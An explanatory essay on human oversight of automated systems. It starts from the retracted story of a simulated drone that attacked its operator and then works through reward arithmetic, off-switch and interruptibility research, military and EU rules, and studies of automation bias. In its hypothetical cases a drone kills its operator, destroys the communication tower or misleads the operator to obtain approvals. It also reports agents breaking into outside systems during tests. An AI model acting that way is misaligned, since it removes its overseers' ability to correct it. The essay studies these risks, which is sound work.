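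Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, summarised Hamilton's talk for the society. The story appears near the end of the article, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. In their account, Hamilton described "one simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the "final go/no go". The drone earned points for destroying sites and earned fewer when the operator refused, so it attacked the operator. After its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton told the story in the first person, saying "We were training it in simulation".

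By 1 June, people were quoting the passage on its own. The programmer Willison (2023) copied part of it to his blog, and later added a note that the story was a thought experiment. The Guardian (2023) reported a "virtual test staged by the US military". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023) called it an Air Force exercise. One widely shared tweet summarized the story without mentioning the simulation, although the attached screenshot did mention it.

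The society published a correction on 2 June. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (Full Fact, 2023) quotes the notice, in which Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run that experiment or tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation, but argued that nobody would need to run it to see that a drone attacking its operator was a "plausible outcome". The Air Force issued its own denial the same day. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation."

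Stefanek also said that reports had probably taken Hamilton's words out of context, but the context does not explain why he said "we were training it" about something nobody had trained. Full Fact could not find out who had invented the scenario. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* pointed out that a Pentagon press office might not know about an obscure simulation at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton worked. That possibility weakens Stefanek's denial but not Hamilton's own. Hamilton was the only source for the story, and he withdrew it. Full Fact found no evidence that the incident happened as he first described it, and *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed ...* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the claim false.

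The false version is still easy to find. TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which was online in May 2026, presents an imaginary death as real. The Daily Wire's *USAF Chief Says AI-Drone 'Killed' Human Operator During Simulation Test*, which was online a month later, reports that Hamilton had clarified that the death was simulated, when he had said that there was no simulation.

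### Ten targets and three refusals

A small example can check the story's logic. Suppose a mission has ten targets, the drone earns 10 points for each one it destroys, and the operator will refuse permission for three of them. Suppose also that the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to. If it obeys the operator, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator before the mission starts, nobody refuses any target and it earns 100 points, 30 more than by obeying.

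In the story, the trainers then penalized the drone for harming its operator. If the penalty is 50 points, killing the operator earns 100 − 50 = 50, which is worse than obeying. But destroying the radio tower harms nobody, so the drone still earns 100.

Changing the default so that no signal means no permission solves that problem. A drone that destroys the tower at the start then can't get permission for any target, so it scores 0. If it first destroys the seven approved targets, it already has its 70 points and gains nothing more by destroying the tower.

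| Rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Mislead the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone may fire unless told not to | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with a 50-point penalty for harming the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same penalty, but no signal means no permission | 70 | −50 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty applies only to actions that the designers thought of, and a drone could instead escape refusals by flying out of radio range or switching off its own receiver. The penalty is also large enough to deter the drone only on a small mission. With a hundred targets and thirty refusals, obeying earns 700 points, while killing the operator earns 950 even after the penalty.

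The new default covers every way of losing the signal, including those that nobody listed. However, an enemy can now stop the drone by jamming the radio, and a payment system that works this way halts when its only approver is ill. Organisations will be tempted to go back to the old default to avoid such stoppages, but doing so would bring back the incentive to cut the link.

None of the three rules deals with the last column. A drone that makes a forbidden target look like a permitted one can get ten approvals out of ten and earn 100 points without damaging anything. A penalty for lying would work only if someone discovered the lie, and an operator who sees the target only through the drone's cameras is unlikely to discover it. The operator needs information that does not come from the drone to remove this incentive, or at least make it harder to act on.

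The arithmetic shows that the drone would gain from the attack, but not that it would discover this. A system that learns by trial and error has to try a strategy by chance before it can learn to repeat it. For the drone to learn this one, someone would have had to build a simulator in which it could destroy the operator and the tower, and in which the refusals then stopped. Learning systems do find odd shortcuts in the environments programmers build for them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions one that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A system that could plan, and already knew that orders arrive by radio, would not need to find the strategy by chance. Hamilton's claim is therefore reasonable as a statement about incentives, but it is not a prediction about any particular drone.

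There is also real evidence of agents overstepping their limits. The independent evaluator METR, in August 2026, and the AI company Anthropic, in September, reported that AI agents had broken into real outside systems during tests.

### An approval that nothing enforced

In the story, the drone already needed its operator's approval for each strike. People who retell it as an argument for human approval tend to miss this, though Stratton and Kehrt, writing for The War Horse, note that the operator had final authority over each target. The lesson therefore can't be to add a human who approves strikes.

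The operator's approval did not work as a safeguard because the drone could fire without it. In the story, the drone could fire freely once the operator was dead, so its weapons had never depended on a "go". The attack also shows this, since no operator would have approved that shot. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator was only on the loop, with a veto that worked only while the operator was alive and in radio contact.

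The War Zone asked similar questions when the story broke. If the system needed human input before a strike, had it been able to rewrite its own rules? Why did it lose points for attacking its own side, when a geofence (a software limit on where an aircraft can operate) could have prevented the attack? Was there a separate switch that could shut down its weapons or engines?

A penalty lowers the drone's score but leaves it able to fire. A lock on the firing circuit prevents the drone from firing without a signal from the operator, regardless of its score. The lock has to cover every shot, including shots at things not on the target list, and the drone must not be able to alter the lock or forge the signal.

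Researchers have tested this kind of external limit on real aircraft, although not on weapons. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a system through which AI models fly drones from plain-English instructions. During one flight, a script ordered the aircraft to a point 30 metres outside its geofence, so the test did not depend on how a model behaved. The server refused the command, and the aircraft held its position, then landed normally. The team also tested a radio kill switch on both of its GPS-guided aircraft.

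In another trial on a real aircraft, someone planted an instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs. The model refused, and the aircraft never armed. But this protection depended on the model, and another model, or the same one on another day, might have complied. The server's refusal would be the same whichever model was flying. Each safeguard was demonstrated only once, so these trials cannot establish how often either would fail.

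A weapons policy or a company handbook can require a person to approve every serious action, but the requirement won't stop software that is able to act without approval. At PocketOS, for example, a rule requiring sign-off would not have saved the database unless the hosting company's system had enforced it.

An article in War on the Rocks accepts that the case was hypothetical but treats the drone as an example of the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want, not only what they explicitly tell it to do. On this reading, the fault was in the points. That is compatible with the argument for enforcement, and the last column of the table shows why both the points and enforcement matter. A lock on the weapon prevents the drone from firing without a "yes", but not from obtaining a "yes" by deception. Preventing such deception depends on what the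 drone is trying to achieve.

### Giving a machine a reason to accept refusal

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would choose to leave its off switch working. In its model of one human and one robot, the robot moves first. It can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

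Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Its options have these expected values:

- **Act immediately:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- **Drop the action:** 0
- **Ask a person who knows which case it is:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Asking is worth 6 more than the best alternative, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the other options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

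The imagined drone had no such doubt about its goal. It earned 10 points for every target it destroyed, whatever the operator thought, so a refusal only kept it from earning points. The robot in the off-switch game would treat the same refusal as evidence that destroying the target was a mistake, and would have no reason to stop the operator from refusing.

The result depends heavily on the human's judgement. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 7 × (1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*, which is better than acting immediately as long as *e* is below about 46%. The robot is so unsure that even a poor judge is worth consulting. But if the robot is 99% confident that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot should ask only if the person is wrong less than about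 2% of the time. If that confidence is misplaced, the robot will bypass a competent person who could have corrected it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which bypassing the human is right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's decisions are reliable and the toddler cannot correct them.

They also analyse a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of asking is

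*Δ* = *σ*² · *R* − |*μ*| · *C*

Here *R* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value, and *C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human's decisions were random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that the original analysis unrealistically assumes the bell curve and a particular pattern of human error, and that it does not treat the human as a full player in the game.

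In this model, asking a person who routinely approves everything is worth 1 in the example above, the same as acting immediately. Any delay then makes asking the worse choice. Even a robot that acted only in the human's interests would have no reason to consult someone who approves every request without reading it.

Another assumption is that the robot has no relevant information that the human lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption and find that an AI system helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, an agent may have read ten thousand lines of logs and concluded that a restart is safe, while the engineer has seen only an alarming summary and would refuse. Letting the two communicate never reduces their expected shared benefit, but limited communication can make the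 AI defer to the human less often than it would with none.

In the original model, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself. Designers also can't solve these problems by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would defer readily but be of little use.

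Orseau and Armstrong instead aim to keep the machine from learning from being stopped. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting a box indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. A robot that learns from shutdowns might also learn to disable its shutdown button.

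"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines such an agent as one that, in the long run, behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever the agent actually does next, so a forced stop does not lower the estimate. A similar method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, even if it was forced. Interruptions therefore bias its estimates, but a small change to the method removes the bias.

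The proofs for these two methods assume a limited environment where the robot can always get from any situation to any other and interruptions still leave it enough freedom to try everything. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can easily have the same property. The reinforcement learning methods that companies commonly use on language models are policy-search methods.

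They also assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, and the drone's designers had not. If its trainers had treated each refusal as an interruption, the drone would not have learned that it lost 30 points because of the operator, so it would not have learned to attack the operator or the tower. But it would still have earned points for the three forbidden targets, so it would have tried to destroy them on every mission, and the operator would have had to stop it every time.

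## What military rules and civilian law require

The operator in the drone story had to approve every strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule for real weapons, though many people assume that American rules require it. The Pentagon has encouraged that belief. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who claimed in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". European law on civilian decisions also requires prior human approval less often than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

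### Judgment without approval of each strike

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that the people who command and operate a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and does not require manual control. It adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, although the press often reports that it does.

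A 2018 government paper defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. That is reasonable, since a battery that shoots down incoming missiles needs different rules from a drone that hunts trucks. But when a standard has no fixed content, it is hard to prove that anyone has broken it. An officer who thought carefully before launching a drone, but had no contact with it afterwards, could claim to have met the standard.

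The directive is more exact about categories of weapon, which depend mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | Usual label | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

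Even the first category does not guarantee a sign-off for each shot. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one, relying on an approval that a commander gave for a different situation.

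Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the missile will detect only targets an operator has chosen. Nothing in the missile enforces the operator's choice, so it depends on the crew following procedure.

Operating procedure can also determine the category of a whole weapon. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can carry out an entire mission by themselves. An operator still makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A new instruction to crews could move the drone from "in the loop" to "on the loop" without changing the aircraft. The directive addresses this by forbidding commanders to use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval.

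That approval comes from the senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before forces use it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for further input. They also check the testing, the legal review and the protection against tampering. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

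The senior review is a real human approval, but of a type of weapon, often years before anyone fires one. This makes it much more like setting operating limits than signing off on individual decisions. It also partly meets the tracing condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, since the armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The review also does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons target equipment and not people. This exemption makes sense because there is little time to respond, but Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 while performing this kind of defense.

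Outsiders can hardly judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the reviews. Congress now sees more, since by law it receives an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the department must notify it of waivers.

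The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, and AI that analyses intelligence and proposes targets has widened this gap. NOTUS relays reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If a person selected each target, every weapon involved could count as semi-autonomous, even if software did most of the analysis. Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its reportedly outdated data listed as a military facility, so an officer who checked the strike against the same data would not have found the mistake.

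### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which mainly aims to speed up AI adoption by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum holds commanders responsible for lawful use and requires systems to be "controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a person on the loop. It does not include the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

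Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He mainly worried that a rushed revision would weaken testing and review, and so lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an accident might lead an ally to withdraw the bases and overflight rights that American forces depend on, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into causing one. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him later that month.

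Michael Horowitz, the former official assigned to update the directive in 2022, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and that Congress should put the human role into law. Reliable weapons would still require human judgment, because the software may select the wrong target even if the weapon always hits what the software selects.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It could have finished one without releasing it, although the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days. The 2023 text remains the latest public version, and claims about what a new one contains have no public basis. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department is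 also setting up a command for drones and robotic systems, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Congress may settle part of the question first. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law and give it some content. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to:

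- allow human supervision, and include a way to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of how they selected targets

The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in a central repository.

Almost everything on that list helps a person on the loop. The draft would also bar the military from using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon or, as NOTUS reports, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. Elsewhere the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems, so it did not intend to require approval for every shot. The testing office that would check these weapons faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut, and the new criteria would have little effect without testers.

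### Agreement on words between governments

Other governments use similar phrases of different strengths, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several. Britain's rule is "appropriate human oversight", NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control". Until someone defines "meaningful", it is unclear whether the last phrase, which sounds the strictest, would forbid anything the others allow.

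A group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states, has tried to be more specific. Its working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By August 2026 the draft also prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to a paragraph with four practical measures for exercising human judgement and control. The group's chair told the United Nations that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

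On 21 November 2026, the treaty's members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

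The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are defensible. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now have to produce the instrument itself, but no state has accepted a new obligation.

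The United States and China also made statements about human control that month, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling reporters that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

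Being "involved" is also a weak standard, because a general who sets a drone's search area on Monday is involved in the attack it makes on Tuesday. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower but clearer statement, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. It regulates "high-risk" civilian systems, including those that rank job applicants, score borrowers, grade students, assess claims for public benefits or help to keep power and water supplies safe. Article 14 obliges the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

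- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

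Article 14 requires that a person be able to do each item on the list, but not that anyone do so before the system acts. A company could satisfy the article with a person on the loop if that were proportionate to the risk. Unlike Utah's pilots of AI prescribing, the article does not fix how many cases a person must check.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is full sign-off, because the process stops without them. Separate verification matters because a second person who merely sees that a colleague has said yes adds little. However, EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work, even though a false match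 in these settings can lead to someone being detained.

None of these requirements applies yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

### When a human decision still counts as automated

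An older European rule has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still state their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Ji found that most writing about oversight leaves out the person subject to the decision. The GDPR gives that person a role, though only after the decision is made.

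Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a token human review does not exempt a decision. Under guidance issued by European data protection authorities in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", so a bank could not escape the rule just by having an employee click "confirm". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

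In the SCHUFA case, the human and the machine belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

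If that argument had succeeded, OQ would have had no remedy. The lender could have said that its own staff decided, and it could not have explained a formula it had never seen. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument on 7 December 2023, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

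The judgment fits the way Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide work. Software did the analysis and a person chose the action, but the choice followed the analysis so closely that the court treated the two as one. The test is practical because it depends on what happens to people with low scores, not on how the lender is organised. Its weakness is that "strongly" is imprecise. The test clearly covers a lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores, but a lender that refuses 60% may be using the score as one factor among several, or its staff may be overruling it at random.

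### Whether requiring a human can make things worse

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and objected to the whole approach. He makes the empirical claim that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it. If so, he argues, promising human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, because officials can answer every complaint about its quality by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

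*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows how the second problem can arise. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, when sentencing. It required written warnings about the score's limits and ruled that the score must not determine the sentence. The court accepted the tool partly because it trusted judges to use their discretion, even though neither they nor the defendant could examine how the program weighed its factors.

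Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. This process would be slow and more demanding than naming an overseer. It would be hard to apply to every minor tool in a large government, but much easier to defend for decisions about prison, benefits or child protection.

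A related criticism, which gained the name "humanwashing" in 2026, is that when legal duties apply only to fully automated decisions, organisations have an incentive to avoid them by naming a human who does almost nothing. Suppose a lender processes 10,000 applications a year. If it fully automates the decisions, Article 22 applies, with its limits and its right to human intervention. If an employee spends thirty seconds approving each decision, or about 83 hours a year, the lender can argue that the article does not apply, even if the decisions are identical.

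Directive 3000.09 creates a similar incentive. A weapon that selects its own targets generally needs two rounds of senior approval, but one whose operator selects a "specific target group" needs neither. A programme office that is short of time therefore has a reason to add an operator and interpret "specific" broadly. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews, so any such case would probably not become public.

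Regulators accept much of the diagnosis. In its 2025 briefing on human oversight, the EDPS treats many common assumptions about overseers as too optimistic. Ofqual's powerless advisory group is the kind of case Green had in mind. But the EDPS still calls for effective oversight, by people with the authority, time, information and training to change the outcome. On this view, using a nominal reviewer breaches the rules but is not a reason to drop them.

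The reply works better against humanwashing than against Green. SCHUFA and the Uber ruling show that courts will examine whether human involvement is real, so a company that names a nominal reviewer takes at least a legal risk. Green's second claim is also weaker against the AI Act than against Article 22, because the Act separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards of accuracy, robustness and data quality, and having an overseer does not exempt a company from them. His first claim is unaffected, because if a trained reviewer with enough time and full authority misses most errors, the organisation can comply with every rule described here and protect almost nobody.

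An inspector cannot tell from compliance records whether a reviewer is really checking the decisions. If the reviewer changed none of the last thousand, the software may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To find out, someone has to give the reviewer decisions with known errors and count how many the reviewer misses.

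## How often reviewers catch a bad action

For decades, researchers have planted errors in people's work and counted how many go unnoticed. People usually miss more than the rules on human oversight assume, and two separate mechanisms contribute to this.

Automation bias can affect even the first decision of the day, because a person who has already seen the machine's answer looks less hard for evidence against it. Approval fatigue builds up over many decisions, as people see one harmless request after another and come to think that reading them is a waste of time. A doctor who consults a diagnostic program twice a week risks automation bias but hardly any fatigue, whereas a programmer who answers two hundred permission prompts a day risks both. Sending people fewer requests reduces fatigue, but they may trust the machine just as much on the requests that remain.

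### Trusting the machine over the evidence

The classic experiment on automation bias dates from 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students used a simple flight simulator, where they tracked a target, watched gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

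Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students with only the gauges missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, resisting about 35% of them. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed it against gauges they knew to be accurate.

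The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. A machine can therefore improve average performance while making people worse at catching its mistakes, and an organisation that tracks only the average will not notice that decline.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of whether they checked.

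Medical studies show the same effect with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

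Teaching doctors about AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

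Warnings can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through similar cases, and half of ChatGPT's suggestions again contained errors. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, which the researchers computed from the judgements of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the suggestions.

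Other recent studies report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI advice. In 7% of the AI-aided estimates, the experts followed wrong advice and abandoned a correct earlier judgement. The 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often the experts missed an AI error. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

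#### Does it happen to people doing their own jobs?

A reasonable objection is that many of these experiments test people on unfamiliar tasks that they have no reason to care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this objection. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who gain by finishing quickly, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. Among the nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

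The best counterexample is a randomised trial in child protection, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Some workers saw an algorithm's risk predictions while deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. These workers moved investigations towards children at greater risk without following the predictions mechanically, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Grimon and Mills calculate that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

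Human-resources and banking staff did less well. In a European Commission experiment, 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove the influence of participants' existing biases.

That second finding is a reason not to treat disagreement with a machine as proof of good review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, describes judges who override algorithmic recommendations very often. Some of these judges outperform the algorithm, but in sentencing, the offender's race also helps to predict when a judge will depart from its advice. An override rate shows how often a person rejects recommendations, but measuring a catch rate also requires knowing which recommendations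 were wrong.

### Clicking through

Approval fatigue is easiest to see among programmers, because coding agents ask for permission so often. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time. They approved familiar-looking prompts without much thought and sometimes skipped review entirely when they were in a hurry. Their approval records might look like evidence that they had come to trust the agent, when they only wanted to finish their work.

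Many people go further and stop the requests altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

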